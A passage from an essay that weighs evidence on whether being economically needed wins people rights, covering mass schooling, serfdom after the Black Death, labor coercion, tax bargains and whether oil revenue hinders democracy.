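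The study cannot show that strikes were why the workers succeeded. A country with enough industrial workers to lead a movement also has more towns, schools and newspapers than most, and statistical controls capture such differences only roughly. Workers may also wait to join until a government is already in trouble. The article's comparison of Tunisia and Egypt in 2011 has similar problems. Organized labor was part of the broad coalition that helped Tunisia become a democracy, while Egypt's movement drew mainly on urban professionals. But Egyptian workers also went on strike in the last days of President Hosni Mubarak's rule, and Egypt's army was much more powerful than Tunisia's.

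### Did employers want educated workers?

Employers who need skilled workers may support public spending on them even without a strike or the threat of one. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that this is why industrialists came to favor mass schooling. In the early factories, an owner could put almost anyone to work. As machines became more complex, owners earned less from each new one unless the worker running it had some education.

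A tax can overcome von Knebel's objection that a single factory owner had little reason to pay for schools. Suppose that educating a child costs 5 and later raises profits by 8, but the child is equally likely to work for any of 100 firms. A firm that paid alone could expect to get back only 0.08. A tax on all 100 firms would cost them 5 together and return 8, so they would gain from public schools even if they paid the full cost.

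Galor and Moav cite as evidence the vote on England's Education Act of 1902, which expanded secondary schooling. MPs were more likely to support it if they represented areas whose industries used more skilled labor. However, the act also caused a bitter religious dispute by giving local tax money to church schools, and MPs' votes are an indirect guide to what factory owners wanted.

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan gives a very different account of primary schooling in *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), for which she assembled data on 109 countries over 200 years. On average, state-controlled primary schools appeared about a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries that democratized, most children already had access to primary school, and democratization did little on average to raise enrollment. It did raise enrollment where most children had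 been without schools, which may be why enrollment grew so quickly in Britain after 1867.

Paglayan thinks many rulers built schools to teach obedience. Prussia ordered rural children to attend school in 1763, when it had few factories that needed literate workers. In a second study, from 2022, she found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary education after civil wars and other internal conflicts. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded primary education most in the provinces that had rebelled.

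Her evidence seriously weakens any claim that mass schooling began because employers needed skills or because poor people could vote. It weakens Galor and Moav's account of later reforms less, since a state might teach catechism and discipline in 1763 and technical subjects in 1902. Schools also did not reliably produce obedience. In 1849 King Frederick William IV of Prussia told a conference of teacher trainers that they were to blame for the previous year's revolution.

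## When scarce labor was bound instead of freed

Many of the rural children whom Prussia ordered to school in 1763 belonged to families that could not leave their lord's estate without his permission, because he needed their labor. If a valuable worker is free to leave, an employer has to offer him something to stay. An employer with enough force or legal power can stop him from leaving instead, and gains more by doing so when the worker is more valuable. Economists call this labor coercion, which means obtaining work by force or legal restraint instead of by wages alone. It challenges the idea that being needed brings people rights.

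### Free land and landowners who don't work

The economist Evsey Domar (1969) argued in *The Causes of Slavery* that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working, but never all three.

Suppose a peasant family can grow 100 bushels of grain a year on any plot and needs 40 to survive. If anyone can take up good land, no family will work for a landowner who offers 70 bushels. He has to pay 100, which leaves him nothing. If the government gives all the land to a landowning class, families have to work for somebody, but landowners with empty fields still bid against each other until pay is close to 100. For landowners to live off the 60 bushels each family can spare, the government must also forbid peasants to move.

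| Situation | Family produces | Family keeps | Landowner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can take land | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Landowners hold all the land, but peasants can move | 100 | Almost 100 | Almost 0 |
| Peasants cannot move | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Crowded land, peasants can move | 70 | 40 | 30 |

In the last row, the population has grown so much that one more family would add only 40 bushels to the harvest. Free families accept 40 because they have nowhere better to go, and the landowner collects rent without forcing anyone.

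Domar also explained why owners may keep serfs even if free people work better. An owner gains by freeing serfs only if their extra output is worth more than their extra pay. Suppose a serf family produces 100 bushels and receives 40, and would produce 120 if free. While land is plentiful, the owner would have to pay the free family about 120, so he would get 20 more bushels but pay out 80 more. On crowded land, he would have to pay it little more than 40, so he would gain by freeing it.

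Domar took the idea from the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars against its neighbors and could not pay for its army out of taxes, so it gave cavalrymen estates to live on. The peasants who worked these estates were still free. After 1552, Russia's conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, and many peasants left the center of the country. Magnates could attract those who remained by offering privileges and protection, so they favored free movement. Ordinary cavalrymen could not compete and wanted the peasants barred from leaving. The government needed the cavalrymen as soldiers and sided with them. The army depended on the peasants' labor, but they gained no rights from this, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs.

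Domar knew that free land alone does not produce serfdom. In the northern United States it produced family farms. Serfdom also requires a government that will enforce bondage, and he admitted that he could not explain when governments do this. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* turned the argument into a formal model in which the outcome also depends on who initially owns the land.

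### After the Black Death

The plague of 1346 to 1353 killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. England's rulers responded much as Domar would expect. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages at pre-plague levels and punished workers who left before their term was up. Courts fined thousands of people, but many employers quietly paid more, and serfs slipped away to manors that had lost their tenants. In 1381 rebels marched on London and demanded an end to serfdom. King Richard II granted them charters of freedom, then revoked the charters within weeks. But lords kept losing tenants and gradually accepted money rents in place of forced labor. By 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared without any law abolishing it, and wages bought roughly twice as much as before the plague.

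Farther east, governments restricted peasants more tightly.

| Country | Restrictions on workers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1351: cap on wages. 1388: laborers need a letter to leave their district | Serfdom almost gone by 1500 |
| Poland | 1496: only one peasant a year may leave each village. 1520: at least one day of unpaid labor a week | Labor dues last into the nineteenth century |
| Brandenburg-Prussia | 1653: where serfdom is customary, peasants must prove that they are free | The king announces its end in 1807 |
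| Russia | 1497: peasants may leave only around one date in November. 1649: lords may reclaim runaways however long ago they fled | The Tsar frees the serfs in 1861 |

The historian Michael Postan argued that the plague freed English serfs by giving them other places to go, such as vacant farms and town workshops. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) reports that the economists Douglass North and Robert Thomas applied this reasoning to the rest of western Europe. The historian Marian Małowist found a similar effect in eastern Europe before the plague, when lords with too few people made concessions to them.

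In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner objected that population had fallen in both eastern and western Europe, so the decline couldn't explain why serfdom weakened in the west and grew stronger in the east. He thought the outcome depended on the relative strength of lords and peasants. Western villages had long managed common fields and resisted their lords together. East of the Elbe, lords had often organized the settlement themselves, and he thought villages there were less able to act together. Postan and John Hatcher replied that they had never claimed population alone determined the outcome. Heide Wunder pointed out that villages in eastern Germany had strong communal institutions too.

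Any direct comparison is also weaker because the eastern laws came between 140 and 300 years after the plague, leaving plenty of time for other changes to intervene.

Domar conceded that his theory could not explain England. He suggested that landowners were too divided to press for serfdom, because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other lords' peasants to be free to move to their land. He also considered whether lords needed fewer workers because they had switched from crops to sheep, but exports of English wool and woolen cloth fell by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400.

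### Why scarcity can work either way

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which both Postan and Domar can be right. An employer first decides how much to spend on "guns", which stand for anything from armed guards to friendly courts, and then offers a worker terms. If she refuses, he inflicts a punishment *g* before she gets away, so refusing is worth *ū* − *g* to her, where *ū* is her outside option, or what she would get by leaving. If she accepts, she chooses her effort *a*, which is also the chance that the work succeeds. Success yields *x* units that sell at a price *P*, and the employer pays her only when she succeeds.

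Each unit of threat lets the employer cut this payment by one unit. That saves him an average of 0.8 a season if the worker tries hard enough to succeed in eight seasons out of ten, but only 0.4 if she succeeds in four. He therefore adds guns until the cost of one more equals this average saving, *a*. Because the saving rises with her effort, an employer who wants more effort also uses more force.

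Productivity usually benefits workers, but a coerced worker in the model is better off with an unproductive master, because a productive one coerces her more. She also has a reason not to learn skills that would be useful only to her master.

Employers use less force on workers who have better options elsewhere, though one might expect them to use the most on the people keenest to leave. These workers must be paid more to work hard, so the employer settles for less effort, and force then saves him less money.

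A shortage of workers raises the price of what they produce, which encourages coercion, but it also raises their pay elsewhere, which discourages it. Coercion increases if the value of success, *P* × *x*, rises by more than pay outside the estate. The following numbers are invented.

| | Value of a successful harvest | Pay outside the estate | Gap | Effect on coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the population falls | 100 | 40 | 60 | |
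| Afterward, with few towns | 130 | 50 | 80 | Increases |
| Afterward, with towns and vacant farms | 110 | 80 | 30 | Decreases |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western Europe resembled the last row. In the east, towns were few and weak, and western buyers wanted the grain that estates produced. This is plausible, but the demand for grain came from abroad, not from the shortage of workers, and Poland's grain exports grew most after 1550, when its main laws against peasant movement were already in place. Weak towns can't be the whole explanation either. Cairo was far larger than London, yet serfdom also became entrenched in the Middle East, according to *Labor Markets After the Black Death* (Peters 2010). Peters links this to collusion among landlords, who can benefit from a shortage only if they stop bidding for each other's workers.

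### Villages under the same laws

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of labor scarcity from the effect of different laws. Klein and colleagues therefore studied data from 1757 on 5,199 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. Serfs there needed their lord's consent to move to another village, even one on the same estate.

Villages with more land per household owed more forced labor. Where land per household was lowest, a 10 percent increase went with nearly 4 percent more human labor. When Klein and colleagues also counted the work of the animals that serfs had to bring, the figure was 10 to 11 percent. Both effects were smaller in villages with more land per household and disappeared in the few that had the most.

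To rule out some other explanations, they used only the differences in land that they could trace back to 1654. This works only if nothing that affected both land and forced labor dates from before then, which is a strong assumption because village customs were often medieval. Serfs also owed this labor in return for their land, so part of the result may only mean that larger farms, which had more oxen, owed more labor as rent.

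A sudden loss of people provides a better test. *Contagious coercion* (Raster 2023) studies plagues in Estonia, where German-speaking nobles ruled over Estonian serfs. The plague of 1710 to 1712 killed about 57 percent of the population, but its toll varied widely between neighboring manors, and soil, roads and earlier labor dues do not explain the differences. Manors that lost more people went on to demand more labor for the same amount of land. By 1732 the average manor demanded 27.5 days of labor a week for each *haken* of land, about 6 hectares. A typical household held a quarter to half a haken, so its members together owed some 7 to 14 days a week. A population loss one standard deviation above the average went with about 2 extra days a week per haken. The effect was much smaller after a plague a century earlier.

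Raster attributes the increase to the serfs' lack of alternatives, since nobles controlled access to the towns and helped return runaways. This supports Domar's reasoning, though Raster wrongly credits him with claiming that the Black Death caused serfdom in eastern Europe. Domar discussed the plague only as a puzzle about England.

In Denmark, the government's need for soldiers helped bring back bondage. From 1733, men aged 14 to 36 could not leave the estate where they were born, which gave landowners cheap labor and supplied the army with recruits for its militia. *The Introduction of Serfdom and Labor Markets*, by Jensen, Radu and colleagues, found that farmhands' wages then fell relative to other workers' wages.

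### Prison for quitting a job

Industrial employers used coercion too. Under Britain's Master and Servant law, a worker who left before a contract ended committed a crime and could go to prison for up to three months, while an employer who broke the contract faced only a civil claim. Employers in England and Wales brought roughly 10,000 prosecutions a year in the 1860s and early 1870s.

Naidu and Yuchtman, in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, compared prosecutions of workers with changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal. When the price of a county's main product rose, its employers needed more labor and prosecuted more workers. In a free labor market, workers can most easily leave for better pay during a boom, but the law let employers take them to court instead of raising their wages.

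Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875. Wages then rose more in counties where prosecutions had been common, and they followed changes in labor demand more closely. Naidu and Yuchtman think workers had also gained something from the old law. An employer could afford to keep up wages in a slump if he knew his workers couldn't leave in the next boom, so some workers may have accepted lower but steadier pay. But trade unions campaigned hard for repeal, which suggests that many of their members disliked the arrangement.

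Repeal came eight years after the 1867 Reform Act gave many of these workers the vote. This order of events fits poorly with the claim that being needed wins people political voice. Employers had needed industrial workers for decades and had used the courts to limit what workers could gain from that need. The workers seem to have used their new votes to end this practice.

### Slavery in the Americas

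The American South, with its vast, empty and fertile land, fit Domar's theory so easily that he wondered whether anyone needed the theory to explain it. He was less sure why northern farmers, who also had plenty of land, held so few slaves.

In Virginia, the alternatives open to workers determined who was bound. Tobacco planters at first relied mainly on English indentured servants, who worked for several years to pay for their passage. When wages in England improved in the later seventeenth century, fewer people were willing to come. Planters, still short of labor, turned increasingly to enslaved Africans, who could not refuse to come.

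Europeans also forced people to work where labor was plentiful, as Spain did in the densely populated regions of Mexico and Peru. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite a 2002 study by Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, which found that Europeans were more likely to set up coercive institutions in places with many inhabitants. Masters can therefore have reasons other than scarcity to use force.

The cotton gin, patented in 1794, separated cotton fibers from seeds by machine and greatly raised the value of slave labor. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860, and slaveholders moved or sold about a million of them from the older states to the cotton frontier. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, such a trade makes slaves worse off because more productive owners coerce them more. The model could also explain the economists Robert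 Fogel and Stanley Engerman's disputed finding that Southern slaves were highly productive, since it shows how force can raise output while harming the worker more than it profits the owner.

Britain's Caribbean colonies, which ended forced labor for former slaves in 1838, provide a rough test of how much land mattered. In Barbados, planters owned nearly all the land, so most freed people had to keep working for them at low wages. In Trinidad and British Guiana, many could settle on empty land, and planters brought in several hundred thousand indentured workers from India to replace them. Planters also used the law to make life off the estates harder, for instance by having squatters evicted. Christian Dippel, Avner Greif and Daniel Trefler found in 2020 that where planters lost power in the decades after 1838, imprisonment related to coercion fell and farm wages rose.

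### When need did help workers

English peasants in 1400 and Estonian serfs in 1732 were both in great demand. The English could benefit because a lord with empty farms was glad to take in another lord's runaway, and the authorities couldn't stop him. Leaving only helps workers if some employer will take them in against other employers' wishes. Russian magnates had been willing to do this, but once the government enforced the cavalrymen's claims, peasants often had nowhere to run except the frontier.

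As Brenner argued, organization helped workers when it let them resist together. But it could also keep them from leaving. Russian villages were jointly responsible for taxes, so villagers objected when a man left because they had to pay his share. Bohemian villages reported runaways because those who stayed had to take on more of the burden. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people rose in an organized revolt in 1791 and destroyed slavery there while France was distracted by revolution and war. Planters had needed their labor just as much for the previous hundred years without ending slavery.

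Scarce workers could gain freedom only if rulers were unable or unwilling to enforce bondage. Rulers' need for money and soldiers could lead them to support bondage or to weaken it. The Elector of Brandenburg confirmed his nobles' power over their peasants in 1653 because he wanted the nobles' money for a standing army. French kings taxed peasants directly, so they had some reason to protect them from their lords. In the American Civil War, the Union stopped returning people who escaped from Confederate owners and later enlisted many of the men.

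Russia's rulers bound the peasants in the seventeenth century to support cavalrymen, but by the 1850s they needed a different kind of army, with a large reserve of men who had trained for a few years and gone home. Serfdom made this difficult because a serf became legally free when he joined the army. Serfs usually served for decades, whereas short service would have sent hundreds of thousands of free men back to villages where their families were still serfs. The army's need for peasants had therefore become a reason to free them, though Alexander II also had other reasons to end serfdom in 1861, including fear of revolt.

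## Taxpayers, oil revenue and accountability

The Elector of Brandenburg had to bargain with his nobles in 1653 because he could not easily raise taxes without them. In principle, anyone who can keep money out of a ruler's reach has the same kind of leverage. A ruler who needs the money has to offer its owners some influence over policy, an exchange that political scientists call a tax bargain. A ruler with enough other income doesn't need to bargain, which is why researchers have studied oil states closely.

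### Money that can leave the country

Bates and Lien (1985) modeled this exchange in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, drawing on the rise of parliaments in Western Europe. They argue that a government can sometimes collect more revenue by deferring to the policy wishes of the people it taxes. The more easily those people can move their assets, the better the bargain they get.

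In an invented example, a king taxes merchants and landowners at 25 percent, and each group has an income of 100. Both oppose a war he wants to fight. If he fights it, the merchants will move half their business abroad, but the landowners cannot move their land.

| | Tax paid if the king fights | Tax paid if he keeps the peace | What he gains from peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
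| Landowners | 25 | 25 | 0 |

If the war is worth less than 12.5 to the king, he gives it up to please the merchants. The landowners pay as much tax as the merchants in peacetime and twice as much in wartime, but their opinion doesn't affect his decision. In this model, people gain influence from being able to withhold money, not from paying a lot of it.

Bates and Lien argue that this explains democracy's limits as well as its origins, since some groups can gain control over policy while others gain nothing. Tilly drew a similar contrast in *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. The rulers of Italian trading cities shared power with merchants. Russia's rulers had few merchants to tax, so they gave landlords power over peasants, who could not easily move away or hide their harvest.

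### Taxpayers who choose to pay

In the political scientist Margaret Levi's account, small taxpayers have more leverage. No government can afford to chase millions of people for small sums, so it depends on most of them paying without being chased. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), she called this quasi-voluntary compliance. The law requires people to pay, but they do so partly because they trust the government and feel obliged to. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019), she writes that people trust a government that keeps its promises, makes decisions fairly and punishes those who don't pay their share.

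Suppose 1,000 people each owe 10 in tax, and the government must spend 6 to collect from each person who is unwilling to pay. If 900 people pay willingly, the government keeps 9,400 after collection costs. If only 500 do, it keeps 7,000. The government would therefore gain by spending up to 2,400 to persuade the other 400 to pay willingly. That might mean offering better roads, fairer courts or a say in how it spends the money.

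Levi applies the same reasoning to military service. She describes a volunteer's willingness to serve as "contingent consent" because it depends on how the government behaves. In her view, a government is legitimate only if people both trust it and accept the reasons those particular rulers hold power.

Better tax collection can reduce taxpayers' leverage over the government. Since the 1940s, British and American employers have deducted income tax from wages before workers receive them, so employees who distrust the government can't easily refuse to pay, though they can still vote against it.

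### Parliaments for people with property

The tax bargain doesn't explain how workers gained political voice, because early parliaments represented people with property. From 1430, voters in English counties needed land worth 40 shillings a year. Poorer people also paid taxes, especially after Parliament began taxing beer and other everyday goods in 1643. By the late eighteenth century, taxes on goods produced most of Britain's revenue. Laborers paid these taxes whenever they bought a drink, so they had little opportunity to withhold them. Most laborers could not vote until 1867 or later.

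The bargain may not even explain how England's parliament began. Boucoyannis (2015) argues in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* that the English Crown created a national assembly because it was strong, not because it was short of money and had to make concessions. In the thirteenth century the king ordered great landowners to attend and could penalize those who stayed away. He also ordered counties and towns to send representatives with full power to commit their communities to whatever Parliament decided. Attendance was an expensive duty. A knight's expenses could be double his daily pay for military service, and his community had to cover them.

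In her account, the nobles eventually made Parliament powerful because the Crown taxed them too. This gave them a reason to attend and to organize against the king's demands, and they were strong enough to resist him. In much of continental Europe, rulers could not tax their nobles effectively and negotiated mainly with towns. The assemblies there stayed weak, and many rulers later suppressed them. French communities bargained hard over taxes, but mostly locally, and France developed no lasting national parliament in this period. England's parliament usually agreed to the taxes kings asked for, and the English paid more per head.

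This is a serious objection to the idea that weak rulers create parliaments by asking for money, but it does less to explain how Parliament gained power over the Crown. After helping to remove James II in 1688, Parliament kept firm control of taxation and granted his successors much more revenue than he had received. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining can win further rights once a parliament exists, and argues in *Kings as Judges* (2021) that courts and other institutions shape what it achieves.

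### Tax collectors in Kananga

Historical cases can't easily show whether taxation makes people demand more from their government, because rulers choose whom to tax. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested this in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the country split its provinces, and the government in Kananga lost a diamond-producing area and about 40 percent of its revenue. It decided to collect a property tax that it had never tried to enforce on ordinary households.

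A lottery assigned 253 of the city's 431 neighborhoods to a door-to-door campaign between April and December 2016, while the others waited. In the chosen neighborhoods, collectors registered each property, wrote a taxpayer number on the wall and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. Violence later prevented the final survey in one district, so the main results cover 356 neighborhoods.

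The campaign registered about 79 percent of households and raised the share that paid from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. Weigel then measured two ways people tried to influence the government. People in his survey were invited to one of five public meetings with tax officials. They also received a form for evaluating the provincial government anonymously and could leave it in a box downtown.

| Action | Untaxed neighborhoods | Effect of the campaign |
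|---|---|---|
| Attended a meeting | 17% | +4.5 points |
| Submitted an evaluation | 9.9% | +2.4 points |
| Did at least one of these | 16% | +5.0 points |
| Did both | 3.5% | +2.7 points |

The government canceled later meetings for security reasons, so the share for meetings covers only the 1,934 of 2,913 people in the survey who received an invitation. That is why it is higher than the share who took at least one of the actions. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. The campaign raised what people spent in this way by 43 percent on average. Its effect showed no sign of fading, although these actions came an average of eight months after the tax collection.

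People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who hadn't. Participation was linked to being registered, particularly among people who had not paid. This makes sense if people were bargaining, because someone who has already paid can't threaten to withhold this year's tax. Most comments at the meetings demanded better services or a more responsive government in return for future taxes. One person complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" The campaign may also have convinced people that the government was capable enough to be worth pressing, since people in taxed neighborhoods thought that it knew more about them and that it collected more revenue.

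These owners could not move their houses, but they could refuse to pay because the government rarely punished nonpayment. This extends Bates and Lien's reasoning to people who were far from rich. The results also partly support Boucoyannis, who expects demands for better government to follow taxation rather than precede it.

The experiment measured what citizens did, and its results do not show that Kananga's government gave anyone more power. Congo canceled its elections in 2016 and 2017. The evidence that the campaign affected evaluations is weaker than the evidence for meetings. If the campaign had no effect, there would be about a 6 percent probability of a difference in evaluations at least as large as the one observed. Weigel does not think the results should change how historians interpret the rise of European states.

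### Mass war and taxes on the rich

During the First World War, many governments sharply raised taxes on the rich, who had the most to withhold. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, compares the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries over two centuries.

They found that countries that mobilized a large part of their population for war raised top tax rates much more than other countries. Extending the vote had little clear effect on its own. This fits poorly with the theory that rich people resist democracy because poorer voters will tax them, though top rates do not measure everything voters might take from the rich or spend on the poor.

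Scheve and Stasavage attribute the difference to fairness. When a state conscripts men who own little, letting the rich keep their money becomes hard to defend, especially if some of them profit from the war. People at the time called for the "conscription of wealth". In this account, soldiers' service also affected who paid for the war.

Governments in a total war also need money urgently, and the rich have more of it. But governments can borrow or tax everyday goods instead, and earlier expensive wars had not always led to very high taxes on the rich. When Britain introduced an income tax in 1799 to fund its war against France, even the richest paid only 10 percent. The effects of need and fairness are harder to separate in the twentieth century, because mass wars created both an urgent need for money and a fairness argument for taxing the rich. Many wartime governments also restricted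 sending money abroad, which made it harder for the rich to use the leverage Bates and Lien describe.

### Revenue without taxpayers

A "rentier state" gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxes on its citizens' work. The economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term in a 1970 study of Iran, and Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a book they edited in 1987. Beblawi emphasized that only a small part of the population produces this income, while most people only receive or spend it.

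Oil money could weaken political voice in three ways.

| Channel | What rulers do | Why citizens may lose leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Collect little or nothing from citizens | They have no large payment to refuse |
| Patronage | Give out state jobs, subsidies and contracts | They have less reason to protest and more to lose |
| Paid repression | Hire police, guards and informers | A protest is less likely to succeed |

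Only the first channel depends directly on rulers no longer needing taxpayers. In the second, rulers buy support, much like the handouts in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and in the third they make revolt harder. A ruler could also fund patronage or police with taxes, but he would first have to collect them from people who could object.

### Does oil prevent democracy?

The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known early test, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, in 2001. He compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, measuring how much of each economy came from exports of oil and other minerals. States that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he controlled for income, religion and other differences, and the pattern also appeared outside the Middle East. He found some evidence for both the tax-and-spending and repression explanations.

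A weakness of this comparison is that Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and Saudi Arabia might have been an absolute monarchy without it. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore looked at changes within countries, using data going back to 1800 and statistical controls, called fixed effects, that remove permanent differences between countries. They did not find that oil harmed democracy, and some of their results suggested that it helped.

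In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) argued that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s but wrong about the decades since. Ross was defending his own earlier finding, but he and Andersen used Haber and Menaldo's data and started from their statistical models.

| Study | Main sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross (2001) | 113 states, 1971–1997 | Mainly comparison between countries | More oil, less democracy |
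| Haber and Menaldo | 163 countries, 1800–2006, and 53 resource producers studied individually | Changes within countries | No harm; sometimes a benefit |
| Andersen and Ross | The same data | The same models, allowing oil's effect to change around 1980 | Harm after about 1980 |

These data cover two centuries but contain little information about large oil producers for most of that time. Mexico became the first country to produce oil worth $100 a person, in 2007 dollars, in 1918. Only four countries produced that much in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Even where oil was plentiful, a few Western companies controlled most of the industry outside the West and kept most of the profits. Then, in the 1970s, governments in almost every oil-exporting developing country seized the companies' assets. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of profits rose from 50 percent in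 the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers. The gap is fivefold if oil producers are defined as countries that produced at least $500 worth of oil per person.

Much of the disagreement is over whether to compare oil states with their own past or with states that lack oil. Haber and Menaldo analysed 53 resource producers individually and found that as resource income rose, democracy fell in eight, rose in 19 and showed no clear pattern in 26. But a state can become more democratic and still gain less than it would have without oil. This may be the case if, for example, the average oil state moves from 25 to 35 on a 100-point democracy scale while the average state without oil moves from 45 to 70. Andersen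 and Ross show that the two groups did diverge in this way after the 1970s. Their criticism applies to only part of Haber and Menaldo's study, which also compared producers with countries that had few resources.

The size of the effect is less certain. Using one model, Andersen and Ross estimate how much a country's score fell on the 100-point scale when its annual oil income rose by about $2,600 a person (one standard deviation). The estimated loss over five years is about 1 point if oil's effect changed in 1980, and 4.7 points if it changed in 1984. The estimated long-run losses are smaller, at 0.6 and 2.9 points, although effects in such models normally build up over time.

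The result grows almost fivefold when the break moves by four years, so it can't support a precise estimate. Andersen and Ross expect some uncertainty about the date because governments gained control of their oil at different times. They also think the model understates the effect, because other studies find that oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies.

Oil explains little of the overall variation in democracy. With the period split at 1984, it accounts for about 0.34 percent of the changes in democracy within countries since 1945. Andersen and Ross calculate that this is equivalent to about 3 percent among oil producers after 1984, the only countries where they expect oil to have an effect.

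They admit they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change. Most nationalizations came between 1973 and 1976, but the estimated effect is largest when the break is placed in the mid-1980s, around the time oil prices collapsed. They explain the delay by arguing that the new revenue made oil-rich autocracies strong enough to resist the wave of democratization that reached other countries in the 1980s and 1990s. Many governments also saved or borrowed to soften a fall in prices. This explanation is plausible, but foreign support for the Gulf monarchies could have had a similar effect.

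Later research mostly favors the view that oil harms democracy, with important exceptions. Anar Ahmadov's 2014 meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found a negative relationship overall, though it varied by region. But a meta-analysis can't correct a mistake that most of its studies share, such as treating oil production as independent of politics. Victor Menaldo argued in 2016 that bad government often leads to oil production, because rulers of weak states who can't collect taxes turn to oil.

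Two studies better isolate the effect of geology. In a 2011 study, Kevin Tsui used the timing and size of oil discoveries to estimate that finding 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, left a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy after thirty years. In 2019 Travis Cassidy used the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, and found that oil production reduced both democracy and the ability to tax. He also found that ordinary comparisons often underestimated the harm because better-governed countries were more likely to develop their oil, the opposite of what Menaldo argued.

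### Norway and Venezuela

Norway found its first major oil field in 1969, when both men and women had been able to vote for more than fifty years. It already had strong parties, an independent civil service and a working tax system. The government took much of the industry's profits, but Norwegians continued to pay high taxes. In 1990 parliament set up a fund to save the oil income, and a rule introduced in 2001 limits how much of it governments can normally spend each year. Norway's politicians could have used the oil money to avoid answering to voters, but voters could remove them from office before they did so.

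Earlier democracy also helps explain why oil did not quickly destroy elections in Venezuela. The country became a major oil exporter under the dictator Juan Vicente Gómez, who ruled until 1935. It became a lasting democracy in 1958 and remained one after nationalizing its oil in 1976. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can support democracy in a very unequal country, because governments can help the poor without taxing the rich. Under the earlier theory, this means elites have less to lose by letting the poor vote.

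This arrangement weakened as oil income fell in the 1980s and living standards declined. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and gradually removed limits on his power. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company joined a strike against him that stopped most production. He outlasted them and dismissed about 18,000 employees. When oil prices rose, he controlled both the company and large funds outside the normal budget. After prices fell in 2014, the government of his successor, Nicolás Maduro, became more repressive rather than more willing to share power. Losing oil revenue does not automatically restore citizens' leverage, particularly when the economy collapses, leaving little to tax, and millions of people emigrate.

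### Kuwait and Saudi Arabia

Before oil, Kuwait fit Bates and Lien's theory well. The ruler depended on duties from trade and pearl fishing. When he raised taxes around 1910, leading pearl merchants moved to Bahrain, and he had to make concessions to bring them back. In 1938 merchants forced a later ruler to accept an elected council, though only a small group of notable families could vote. He dissolved it that December after it tried to take control of the oil company's payments. Jill Crystal argued in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990) that once large oil exports began in 1946, the merchants gave up their claim to govern in return for a share of the new wealth.

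But Kuwait then created the strongest parliament in the Gulf. It became independent in 1961, and Iraq immediately claimed its territory. The ruler had an elected assembly write a constitution, probably in part because he wanted his subjects' loyalty. The parliament could question ministers and force them out. At first only some men could vote, and women gained the vote in 2005. Rulers suspended the parliament twice in the twentieth century, and in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwait had an elected parliament despite its oil income, but that income allowed the ruler to close it without losing much tax revenue.

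Saudi Arabia has never had an elected national legislature. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in housing, wages and other benefits, along with 60,000 new jobs in the Interior Ministry, which ran the police. He was combining patronage with repression. Although he did not need Saudis' taxes, he apparently thought they could threaten him.

Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent tax on most purchases in 2018 and raised it to 15 percent in 2020, without offering an elected parliament. This is evidence against any automatic link between taxation and representation. It fits better with the more specific theory that people gain a political voice when their government depends on taxes they can avoid. Shoppers can't easily avoid a tax that businesses collect, and the Saudi government still has oil money.

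Foreigners do much of the work in both countries, making up more than two-thirds of Kuwait's population and about two-fifths of Saudi Arabia's. Their jobs and legal residence usually depend on an employer's sponsorship, and they cannot vote. Saudi oil workers held large strikes in the 1950s, and the king banned strikes in 1956. A foreign worker who organizes a strike today also risks deportation. In 1990 Saudi Arabia withdrew Yemeni workers' privileges because Yemen's government would not support it against Iraq, and roughly 800,000 had to leave. The country needed foreign labor, but it could hire other foreigners.

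### What oil can test

Oil comes closer to a natural experiment than most causes of political change, because rulers don't decide where it lies and few can control its world price. When that price roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, the governments of oil-exporting countries received a great deal of money that their citizens had not earned or agreed to pay. If the need for taxpayers protects political voice, citizens of those countries should have lost some of it.

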